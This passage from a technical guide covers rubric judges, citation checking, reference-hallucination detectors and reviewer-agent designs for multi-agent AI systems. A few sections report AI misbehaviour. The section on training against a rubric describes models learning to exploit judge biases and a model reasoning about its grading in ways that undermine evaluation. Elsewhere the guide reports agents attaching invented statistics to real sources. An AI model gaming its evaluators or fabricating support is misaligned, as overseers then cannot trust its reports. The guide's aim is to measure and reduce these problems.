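With ordinary random error, more candidates still produce a better winner, but half of the winner's apparent lead is judge error. With the rare flaw, more candidates eventually make the result worse. These figures come from the assumptions, not from an experiment with rubric judges. Stroebl and colleagues measured the same process with test suites that accepted incorrect solutions.

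As with test suites, a fair estimate of the winner's quality needs a separate check, such as a second judge that doesn't share the first judge's errors. An orchestrator can also generate fewer candidates, or have a person check that the winner meets the mandatory criteria.

### Training against a rubric

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that Gunjal and colleagues did this in 2025 and got substantially better HealthBench results than from training on simple overall ratings.

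Training on a judge's scores changes the agents, whereas using the scores only to select outputs does not. If an invented statistic gets a high reward, training makes such statistics more common. In the example above, if the share of worthless candidates rose from 2% to 20%, a worthless candidate would get the top score among eight 83% of the time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models trained this way may learn to exploit a judge's biases instead of improving.

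Direct evidence for this with rubrics is limited. A higher HealthBench score after training on rubrics could mean better answers, a better fit to the judge, or both. OpenAI reports a related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes reasons about how it will be graded, not only about the task. In some flagged cases, the model acted on that reasoning in a way that would undermine the evaluation. This shows that the concern is realistic, but not that rubric training caused the behaviour.

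One response is to hide the criteria from the agents, as developers do with some tests for code. OpenAI, for example, leaves the details of its length penalty out of the prompt. Training can still reveal hidden criteria, because the reward rises whenever the agent happens to satisfy one. Agents also need to know what the user wants, so a developer can state the requirements but hide the exact questions, weights and penalties.

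Changing the criteria regularly makes it harder for a model to learn to exploit any one of them. It doesn't help with a bias that affects all of them, such as a preference for longer outputs or for the judge's own, and it makes old and new scores hard to compare. Keeping a fixed set of questions out of training makes the scores comparable again. A program can replace the judge for criteria it can check, such as a word limit, which removes the opportunity to exploit the judge on those criteria.

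The most useful test is whether gains carry over to evaluations not used in training. OpenAI found that improvements on HealthBench Professional predicted improvements in its other held-out evaluations much better than improvements on the older versions did, but it has not published the supporting data. A held-out evaluation that uses the same judge could also have the same bias. Blind scoring by people avoids that problem, although disagreements among the scorers limit how small an improvement they can detect.

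## Checking citations against primary sources

A judge that reads only the report can notice a missing citation, but it can't tell whether a cited page supports the claim. A person or an agent has to open the page to check that. The best page to open is usually the primary source, the document that first recorded the fact, such as a company's accounts or the paper that reports an experiment.

### The procedure

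Suppose a report on an imaginary city contains the sentence below, with links to the bus operator's annual report and the minutes of a council meeting.

> Night buses carried 2.4 million passengers in 2025, a third more than in 2023, because the council cut fares.

The check has six steps:

1. Split the text into single claims. This sentence makes four: the 2025 total, the size of the rise, the fare cut, and the claim that the cut caused the rise.
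2. Resolve each reference, which means working out exactly which document it points to.
3. Open the document itself, not a search engine's summary of it, and save a dated copy.
4. Find the relevant passage. Here the annual report gives 2.4 million passengers for 2025 and 1.9 million for 2023, and the minutes record a fare cut in 2024.
5. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The documents support the 2025 total and the fare cut. They contradict "a third", because the rise was 26%. Neither addresses the cause.
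6. Correct or remove the claim. The report can give the rise as "about a quarter" and mention the fare cut separately, without claiming that it caused the rise.

A program can do parts of this exactly, but most steps also need judgement from a model or a person.

| Step | What a program can do exactly | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | Find sentences and the links attached to them | Separate the claims within a sentence |
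| Resolve the reference | Compare title, authors, year and identifier with a database | Decide whether a near match is the same work |
| Open the source | Test the address and save a copy | Recognise a login page or the wrong edition |
| Find the passage | Search for an exact quotation or number | Find a passage that makes the point in other words |
| Decide on support | Recalculate a percentage | Compare the meaning of the claim and the passage |
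| Correct or remove | Delete a claim and log the change | Write a claim no stronger than the evidence |

Even the exact checks can give wrong results. A number can appear on the page but refer to a different year, and an address can fail a simple test although the page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses in one dataset refused automated requests, mostly at academic publishers. Almost all of these pages worked in a real browser. A program that treated every refusal as a broken link would reject many genuine journal articles.

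When an address returns a "not found" error, Rao and colleagues' tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. A copy shows that the page once existed, and the lack of one suggests that a model invented the address. They describe their rates of invented addresses as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so the method will also count some real pages as invented.

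*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a tool that checks academic references by exact matching first. It removes differences in capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations, then compares each field with records from earlier checks, linked pages, academic databases and finally a web search. If every field matches, it stops. Otherwise, models classify the difference as harmless, unresolved or a sign that the reference was invented.

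Checking claims one by one can mean opening the same page many times. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang and colleagues group all the claims that cite one link, so the judge retrieves each page only once. The judge first reads the title or opening text and stops if the page is about something else.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures for its benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help provide that support.

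Let C be the set of passages that a statement s cites, and let φ(C, s) be 1 if those passages together fully support s, and 0 otherwise. The statement's recall is 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- φ({c}, s) = 0, so c does not support the statement alone.
- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other citations support it without c.

A citation's precision is 1 if the statement it supports has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The benchmark averages recall over statements and precision over citations.

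The table applies this to a report with 10 claims and 12 citations.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Citations | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by one citation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Supported only by two citations together | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Supported by two citations, with a third that adds nothing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cited but not fully supported | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not cited | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 |

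Seven of the ten claims have full support, so recall is 70%. Nine of the twelve citations count, so precision is 75%. A citation that supports half of its claim scores zero, although most readers would call it relevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not account for partial support.

An agent can raise precision without improving the report. Deleting the two citations on unsupported claims would raise precision to 90% but leave recall at 70%. A poor answer can also score high on both measures. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gave nearly perfect citation scores but a poor answer.

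These measures can also help an orchestrator choose among redundant attempts. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, which raised average recall from 73.6% to 84.8%. That gain is partly inflated because they used the same measure to choose and score the answers, but human raters also found the citations better.

### How citations fail

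An invented reference may describe a work that never existed, or mix real and false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, gives the example of a reference with a real paper's title and venue but none of its authors. Searching for the title alone would not catch the error, so the checker has to compare all the fields. It should keep the claim only if it finds a real work that supports it.

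A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that the orchestrator in one research system, TrajectoryKit, repeatedly attached invented statistics to real pages. Checking whether the links worked would not have caught these errors, because they did.

A citation that supports only part of a claim is easier to miss than one that supports none of it, because the passage looks right at first. Suppose a trial found that a drug reduced headaches in adults under 60, and the report claims that it "reduces headaches in adults". The agent can narrow the claim to adults under 60 or find evidence about older adults. Adding a second citation to the same trial would not help.

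A citation may also rely on an outdated version of a source, such as a draft of a paper whose final version corrected the figure, or a web page that has since changed. Hirsch and colleagues checked claims against the text that the agents had retrieved, which avoids mistaking a changed page for an agent's error. The checker also has to open the current version to find out whether a claim still holds.

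The last type is a secondary page cited in place of the original source, such as a news article about a study. The article may support the claim word for word but leave out a limitation stated in the study. The checker should follow the article's references to the study, check the claim against it and cite the study instead. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, warn that authors may also copy faulty reference entries from Google Scholar or reference managers, so an invented reference in a paper doesn't prove that its authors used a language model.

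### When several citations have one origin

False corroboration occurs when several citations seem to confirm a claim independently but all come from the same source. Suppose three subagents investigate a company's new battery, and all report that it charges in nine minutes.

| Subagent | Page cited | Where the page got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Newspaper article | Links to the company's press release |
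| B | Technology blog | Links to the newspaper article |
| C | Industry directory | Names no source, but repeats two sentences of the press release word for word |

All three citations pass a support check because each page contains the claim, but the links and copied sentences all lead back to the press release. The figure therefore has only one source, the company, which has an interest in the answer. A reader who sees three citations might take the figure as well established, so the report should cite the press release and attribute the figure to the company. An independent laboratory test would be a second source.

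To count independent sources, the orchestrator can store each claim's origin with the cited page, then group the citations by origin. A program can follow links and find long identical passages, while a model or person interprets phrases such as "the company announced". If a page gives no source and copies no recognisable text, its origin is unknown, and the orchestrator should not count it as independent. Adding subagents doesn't solve the problem, because an error in a shared origin remains however many subagents cite it.

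*CITADEL*, by Seredensky, Iddings and Small, describes a system that sends questions to several search agents at once and uses a separate agent to criticise the draft report. For a report on the origin of Hawaiian pizza, the critic pointed out that the story relied on the recollections of its inventor, Sam Panopoulos, and asked for independent evidence from interviews with customers or staff. A search agent found no such interviews. It cited two passages but reported that the available information rested mainly on Panopoulos's own statements. This single example doesn't show how common false corroboration is.

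### Choosing better sources

A claim copied accurately from a poor website also passes a support check. Testers saw Anthropic's early research agents prefer content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank highly in searches. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts helped resolve the problem. Content farms often rewrite material from elsewhere, so preferring them probably also makes false corroboration more likely.

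The best source depends on the claim. A manufacturer's website is a good source for a product's current price but a weak one for whether it outperforms its rivals. Subagents therefore need instructions on which kinds of source suit each question, because a general ranking of websites would not be enough.

### Adding citations after writing

The citation agent in Anthropic's research system starts only after the lead agent finishes its research, so one agent can apply the same standard to the whole report.

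A dedicated citation step seems to leave fewer claims uncited, though many of the citations may still not support their claims. *LiveResearchBench* scores how completely a report cites its factual claims, and Wang and colleagues credit explicit citation steps for the high scores of some multi-agent systems. Their own system, Deerflow+, scored 81.4, and Open Deep Research scored 77.2. GPT-5, the model behind both, scored 69.0 working alone with web search. But Open Deep Research's market analyses averaged 68.4 claims per report that their citations didn't support, the most of the three systems they checked for this.

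A citation added after a claim is written may point to a passage that the claim wasn't based on. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model wrote with the passages in front of it. The answers from memory contained almost as many of the expected facts as those written with the passages, so many statements were probably correct but had the wrong passage attached.

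Adding citations after an answer is written works much better if the writer used the documents. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test in which large models wrote answers with citations, and a smaller specialised model then cited the same answers from scratch. On answers from Llama-3.1-70B, precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9% and recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, leaving the combined F1 score almost unchanged. On answers from a second model, F1 fell from 62.3% to 61.0%.

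Neither experiment tested whether the cited passage was the real basis for the claim. This may not matter to a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true, because a passage that fully supports the claim is useful evidence even if someone found it after the claim was written. It matters more to a developer trying to work out why an agent made a mistake, because a citation added later could hide that the agent relied on its memory or on a content farm.

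Looking only for support also creates a bias. A citation agent could cite one document that agrees with the report and ignore five that contradict it. It's safer for the agent to start from the subagents' records of claims and sources. It should also label any sources it finds later, search for contradictions, and return unsupported claims to the lead agent. Citing while writing is open to the original objection too, since a model can write a claim from memory and attach a plausible link.

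### Measured errors in research reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested research agents on 100 tasks written by experts. A model extracted each statement with its link, removed duplicates, and judged whether the linked page's text supported the statement.

| Research agent, 2025 | Citations that support their claim | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
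| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

These percentages are closer to precision than to recall, because they leave out claims with no citation.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found much lower support in reports by newer models. They tested 14 models on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The table gives five of the results.

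| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The agents, tasks and judges were different from those in the 2025 results, so the difference in results doesn't show that citations got worse. Onweller and colleagues also graded strictly. If a passage had one citation at the end, their program assigned it to every uncited sentence before it, although the writer may have meant it for only the last sentence. Their judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. But the gap between relevance and support is large for every model in the table, so a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for a claim.

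Onweller and colleagues found that a smaller share of models' claims were supported when the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. They tested only two models, so the size of the effect in other systems is uncertain.

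*LiveResearchBench* gives the average number of errors per report instead of percentages. GPT-5's market analyses averaged 11.1 invalid links, 10.1 irrelevant links and 43.8 unsupported claims. Its reports for tasks that collect many facts averaged 4.2, 1.7 and 13.3, respectively. A claim with five citations can count up to five times toward the unsupported total, so these figures do not measure the share of claims that were wrong.

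Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall in three openly available multi-agent systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 7.1%. They also compared each agent's output with the material it had received to find where the errors began.

| Agent in AI-Q | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Errors in the final report traced to it |
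|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | None |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher, notes based on the searches | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator, final report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator made fewer mistakes than the researcher but caused most of the errors in the final report, partly because the report doesn't use everything the researchers write. The tracing method also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if both agents mishandled a claim, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

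About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were claims that the agent's input did not support. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, or claims based on uncited notes. Hirsch and colleagues tried two remedies separately on 50 tasks. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Recall has standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for some of the recall gains.

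### Invented references and the tools that find them

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Researchers have since found invented references in many academic papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone.

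Sakai and colleagues searched papers from the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan that GPTZero, a detection-software company, ran on papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

| Conference papers | Papers scanned | Papers with a confirmed invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
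| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) |

All of these papers had passed peer review. Conference organisers have also begun to check references before review. According to Li and colleagues, the chairs of ICLR 2026 rejected 647 submissions for invented references.

Automated checks produce many false alarms when invented references are rare. Sakai and colleagues used a program to search academic databases for each cited title. It flagged 2,950 papers, but people confirmed an invented reference in only 295. Many of the other flags came from misread PDF files or small differences in titles. Of the papers with one flagged reference, 5.5% had a confirmed invented reference, compared with 76.6% of those with four or more.

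CiteTracer detected 97.1% of 957 references that conference chairs had judged to be invented. That set contained no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure how often the tool wrongly flags them. On a separate set of 2,450 test references that mixed genuine and altered ones, its accuracy was also 97.1%. Invented references are much rarer in real reference lists. If 2 references in 1,000 were invented and a tool wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones, it would flag about 30 genuine references along with the 2 invented ones.

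Asking a model to validate references can be much less reliable. *GhostCite* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 38% for language models on this task, with most doing worse than random guessing. It's better to give the model a database record to compare with the reference, as CiteTracer does.

Invented links are easier to remove than unsupported claims. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool to test its links and let it correct them before answering, which cut the share of broken links from 4.9% to 0.8%. Another 20% of the links remained unclassified, mostly because of timeouts, paywalls and blocked requests. The results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to interpret, because the reported rates of invented links are higher than the rates for all broken links, which should include invented ones. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the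 tool had flagged.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. Hirsch and colleagues' checker chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences. Some disagreements were only about the type of citation error, because the six possible labels included different kinds. The people also disagreed with each other on some sentences, and a third person settled those.

Commercial reference checkers are difficult to compare because, as *CiteAudit* (2026) points out, many do not disclose how they work and outsiders can't reproduce their results. Before using a checker, a developer should test it on references already known to be genuine or fake. The test set should contain many genuine references, including the old, obscure and badly formatted ones that are most likely to cause false alarms.

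## Independent reviewer agents

A citation check covers only claims that can be checked against a document. An orchestrator can send work to a reviewer agent to find other problems, such as a bug that no test covers or a bad assumption in a plan. The reviewer can run code, open sources and try cases that the author missed.

### What a reviewer receives and returns

The reviewer needs the original task, the output and tools for checking it. Suppose an agent has written code that refunds cancelled orders. The reviewer gets the request ("refund each cancelled order once, in full"), the code change, the rest of the program and a separate copy for running tests.

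The orchestrator should withhold from the reviewer the author's reasoning and the author's verdict on its own work. If the author wrote "I checked that no order can receive two refunds", the reviewer may accept that statement instead of testing it.

The reviewer returns a list of findings, each with a location and evidence:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | The function `issue_refund`, lines 40–52 |
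| Problem | Two requests that arrive together can both pass the "already refunded" check |
| Evidence | A test sent two requests at once for a $50 order, and the customer received $100 |
| Severity | Critical |

Another agent or a person can repeat this test. A finding such as "this code may have timing problems" gives them nothing to repeat.

A reviewer that finds no problems should list what it checked. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of agents for mathematical research, reviewers look for counterexamples, boundary cases, steps that do not follow, hidden assumptions and circular arguments. The system keeps the records of these reviews with each candidate solution, because a review that finds no problems may only mean that the tests were weak.

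### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent of the author in some ways but not others.

| Kind | What author and reviewer might share | Error that could pass | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The conversation that produced the work | An assumption made early in that conversation | A new session |
| Model | Training and typical mistakes | A misreading that both are prone to | A model from another family |
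| Source | The same web page or document | An outdated figure | A source that the reviewer finds itself |
| Incentive | Instructions or training that favour finishing | A known weakness that neither reports | An instruction to disprove the work |

A model's incentives come from its instructions and from what its training rewarded. Many models approve too readily. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Jain and colleagues measured an "agreeableness bias" in which judges accepted 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Telling a reviewer to find faults counteracts this bias, but may lead it to report faults that do not exist.

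### Self-review, new sessions and other models

Song (2026) compared several of these arrangements in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then inserted five errors into each item. Reviewers looked for the 150 errors, and a program matched their findings to the list of inserted errors. The table gives percentages for seven of the ten arrangements.

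| Reviewer | What it saw | Inserted errors found | Findings that matched an inserted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | Whole conversation | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Request and output | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Output only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
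| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Output only | 23.9 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Output only | 29.3 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Output only | 39.8 | 27.5 | 32.1 |

The second review in the same session was the only condition significantly worse than Opus in a new session with only the output. These data therefore don't show that a new session beats a single self-review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) originally reported that it does, but the corrected version withdraws that claim because the advantage came from the first of three runs and the records of one self-review run were unreliable. Agarwal's paper still cites the original result.

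Using two different models looks more promising. In the most favourable runs, one review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two by Opus found 64 (42.7%). Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. But the gain may only reflect that GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer than Opus. On the 29 items that allowed a comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that chance could explain.

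The best reviewer may depend on the type of work. On code, Opus in a new session had the highest F1 score, at 40.7%. On tutorials, every arrangement with a different model beat every arrangement with Opus. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

Withholding the request as well as the conversation had no consistent effect. It raised the two Gemini models' F1 scores by 2 to 3 points and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged, but the pattern changed when Song counted failed sessions as zero. The errors were edits to finished work, so the experiment hardly covers cases where the work's author misread the request. A reviewer is unlikely to notice a misreading without seeing the request, so it is usually better to include it.

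A broader study supports using a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had openly available models check answers to nine sets of questions and puzzles. They measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own.

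Stronger models gained less from checking their own answers but were better at checking those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already do much of the checking of their own work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% from two older families.

Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku even if it can't solve one, but checking a date from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question. For factual work, checking against a separate source may therefore matter more than using a separate model.

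### Preference for a model's own work

The judges described earlier gave their own outputs higher scores, and reviewers can have the same bias. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song cites a 2026 study by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from outside. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Reviewing the work in a new session, where it is presented as someone else's, might reduce the blind spot, but Song did not measure this.

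A reviewer's bias toward its own work is hard to separate from how difficult the errors are to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of its own correct solutions but only 85.09% of GPT-5's, and was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in other models'. This may be self-preference, or Gemini's errors may be harder to catch, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker verifier, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions, so using a different model as the reviewer helps only if it is good enough to follow the work.

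### Invented findings

In Song's experiment, roughly 70% of findings matched no inserted error. Many of these were likely false, but some were probably genuine defects that the scoring did not count, and the matching program may have missed some matches.

A keyword search classified 187 (9.4%) of the 1,995 unmatched findings by Gemini and GPT-5.4 as products of the reviewer's training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature mentioned in the work did not exist. A reviewer that can look up current documentation should be able to avoid this mistake.

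The reviewers' severity labels poorly predicted which findings were real. The Gemini and GPT-5.4 reviewers labelled 70.0% of their matched findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their unmatched ones. A developer who acted on every finding with those labels would therefore waste a lot of time.

### Specialist review with refutation

One way to remove false findings is to have a second agent try to disprove each one:

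1. Several reviewers inspect the same output in parallel, each looking for one kind of problem.
2. Another agent tries to refute each finding. It receives the claim and its location, but not the first reviewer's reasoning.
3. A coordinator combines findings that describe the same defect.
4. The coordinator ranks what remains by severity, and accepts the work or returns it to the author.

For the refund code, this might produce:

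| Reviewer | Finding | Attempt to refute it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Two simultaneous requests cause two refunds | Fails, because a test reproduces the problem | Critical |
| Security | A customer can repeat a request to get extra money | Fails for the same reason | Combined with the first finding |
| Security | A refund can exceed the price of the order | Succeeds, because every function that calls this code checks the amount | Removed |
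| Performance | The code reads each order from the database twice | Fails | Suggestion |

Combining duplicates before refutation would save a call here, but the coordinator might merge two different defects, and refuting one would then remove both.

A refuting agent can greatly increase the share of reported findings that are real. Suppose reviewers return ten findings, three of them real, and the refuting agent removes 80% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. On average, 2.7 real findings and 1.4 false ones remain, so the share that is real rises from 30% to 66%.

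Agarwal used refutation to look for defects, mostly security flaws, in widely used software. One agent argued that each suspected flaw was real, while two others, which saw the claim but not the argument for it, tried to disprove it from the code. The suspected flaws that survived went through another round with five agents, then a practical test and a review by a model from another family. The process rejected about 135 of some 171 suspected flaws (79%), and four of the flaws it found received official vulnerability numbers.

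The rejection rate doesn't show how many rejections were correct. At least one was wrong, because a flaw in lcms2, a library for managing colour in images, received one of those official numbers after the reviewers had unanimously rejected it. Agarwal reconstructed many of the figures afterwards. It is also unclear which stages were useful, because Agarwal did not test the process with individual stages removed.

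Reviewers made the opposite mistake with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw that would have let attackers decrypt messages. A separate agent with a fresh context then compiled the library, tested it, and found that the flaw did not exist. Agarwal then made a practical test a standard stage of the process.

### Code review at Cloudflare

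The internet services company Cloudflare runs specialist reviewers on its own code, and describes the system and its first month of results in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). When an engineer submits a merge request (pull request), a coordinator starts up to seven reviewers, each with instructions on what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the instructions.

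The coordinator, which runs on a stronger model than the specialists, merges duplicate findings and drops speculative or false ones. It checks uncertain findings against the source code. No separate agent tries to refute every finding.

The coordinator then approves the change or objects to it. It can still approve a change that has a single warning, but it withdraws approval if there are several related warnings and blocks the merge if there is one critical finding. An engineer can override the system by commenting "break glass".

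Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests an average of 2.7 times each. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19 per review, or about $3.25 per merge request. Small changes get fewer reviewers. The average review cost $0.20 for the simplest changes and $1.68 for those that needed every specialist. Any change to security-related files gets the full review, however small it is.

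| Reviewer | Findings | Share marked critical |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Company engineering rules | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| Instructions for coding agents | 6,878 | 0.3% |
| Release | 745 | 2.6% |

Cloudflare states that the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, but its own figures put code quality well ahead.

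Engineers overrode the system on 288 merge requests (0.6%). This rate is different from the false reject rate, because engineers may change correct code to satisfy the reviewer, dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix" or override the system for an urgent repair that it would have approved. Cloudflare doesn't report how many defects the system missed, but says that the reviewers regularly struggle with the reasons behind a system's design, effects on other systems and bugs that depend on exact timing. The double refund is a timing bug, which is one reason to have a reviewer run tests as well as read code.

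### Requiring three approvals

An orchestrator can also have several reviewers judge the whole output and accept it only if all of them approve. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If three reviewers err independently, the results are:

- False accepts: 0.3³ = 2.7%
- False rejects: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Now suppose the reviewers share a blind spot, a group of errors that none of them can detect, which covers 10% of wrong outputs. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so its miss rate m on the other 90% must satisfy

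0.1 + 0.9m = 0.3

which gives m = 22.2%. All three then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ = 11.0% of wrong outputs, about four times as many as before.

| Approvals required | Wrong outputs accepted, independent reviewers | Wrong outputs accepted, shared blind spot | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 14.4% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 41.0% |

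When reviewers share a blind spot, going from three reviewers to five barely reduces false accepts but causes many more correct outputs to be rejected. Replacing one of the three with a reviewer that lacks the blind spot reduces false accepts much more, from 11.0% to 4.3% if the new reviewer misses 30% of every kind of wrong output.

The last column assumes that reviewers reject correct outputs independently. If three reviewers all object to the same 10% of correct outputs, together they reject only that 10%. A low false rejection rate under a strict rule could therefore mean that the reviewers are not independent. A developer can check by giving all the reviewers the same outputs, known to be wrong, and counting how often they all approve.

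### Checking forwards and backwards

Reviewers can also differ in how they check. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used two agents to check solutions to mathematics problems. The forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. The backward agent starts from the final answer and checks whether the solution justifies it and meets every condition in the problem. If a problem asks for a positive whole number and the solution gives −3, the backward agent should notice the missed condition even if every algebraic step is valid.

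Each agent plans its checks, carries them out one at a time and gives a verdict. It can run Python code up to three times. Zhang and colleagues trained one small model, based on Qwen3-4B, for both roles.

When the system decides whether a solution needs revision, it accepts the solution only if both agents judge it correct. Otherwise, it returns feedback to the model that wrote the solution. When the system chooses among many solutions, it averages the two agents' confidence scores for each one and picks the solution with the highest average. The table gives the accuracy of the solution chosen from 128 attempts.

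| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 51.9% | 36.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step | 70.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 95.4% |
| AgentV-RL | 79.0% | 57.4% | 53.3% | 93.3% |

On MATH500, AgentV-RL scored 6.6 points higher than the ordinary version of the same model, and access to Python contributed only 1.6 of those points. The 25.2% gain highlighted in the paper's abstract is relative to a model that gives each solution a single overall score.

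Both agents also had to agree in the revision tests. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, about 37% of the initial solutions were correct. One round of feedback raised this to 75.6%, compared with 64.9% when ordinary Qwen3-4B gave the feedback. More rounds did not always help. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose to 40.0% after the first round and fell to 33.3% after the second, though this set has only 30 problems.

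Using both agents beat using either one alone but took about twice as much computation. A full check averaged 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds, compared with 4,114 tokens and 159 seconds for the forward agent alone. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether requiring agreement works better than another way of combining the verdicts. Because both agents run on the same model, a misunderstanding of the mathematics could also get past both of them.

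### Does debate beat a vote?

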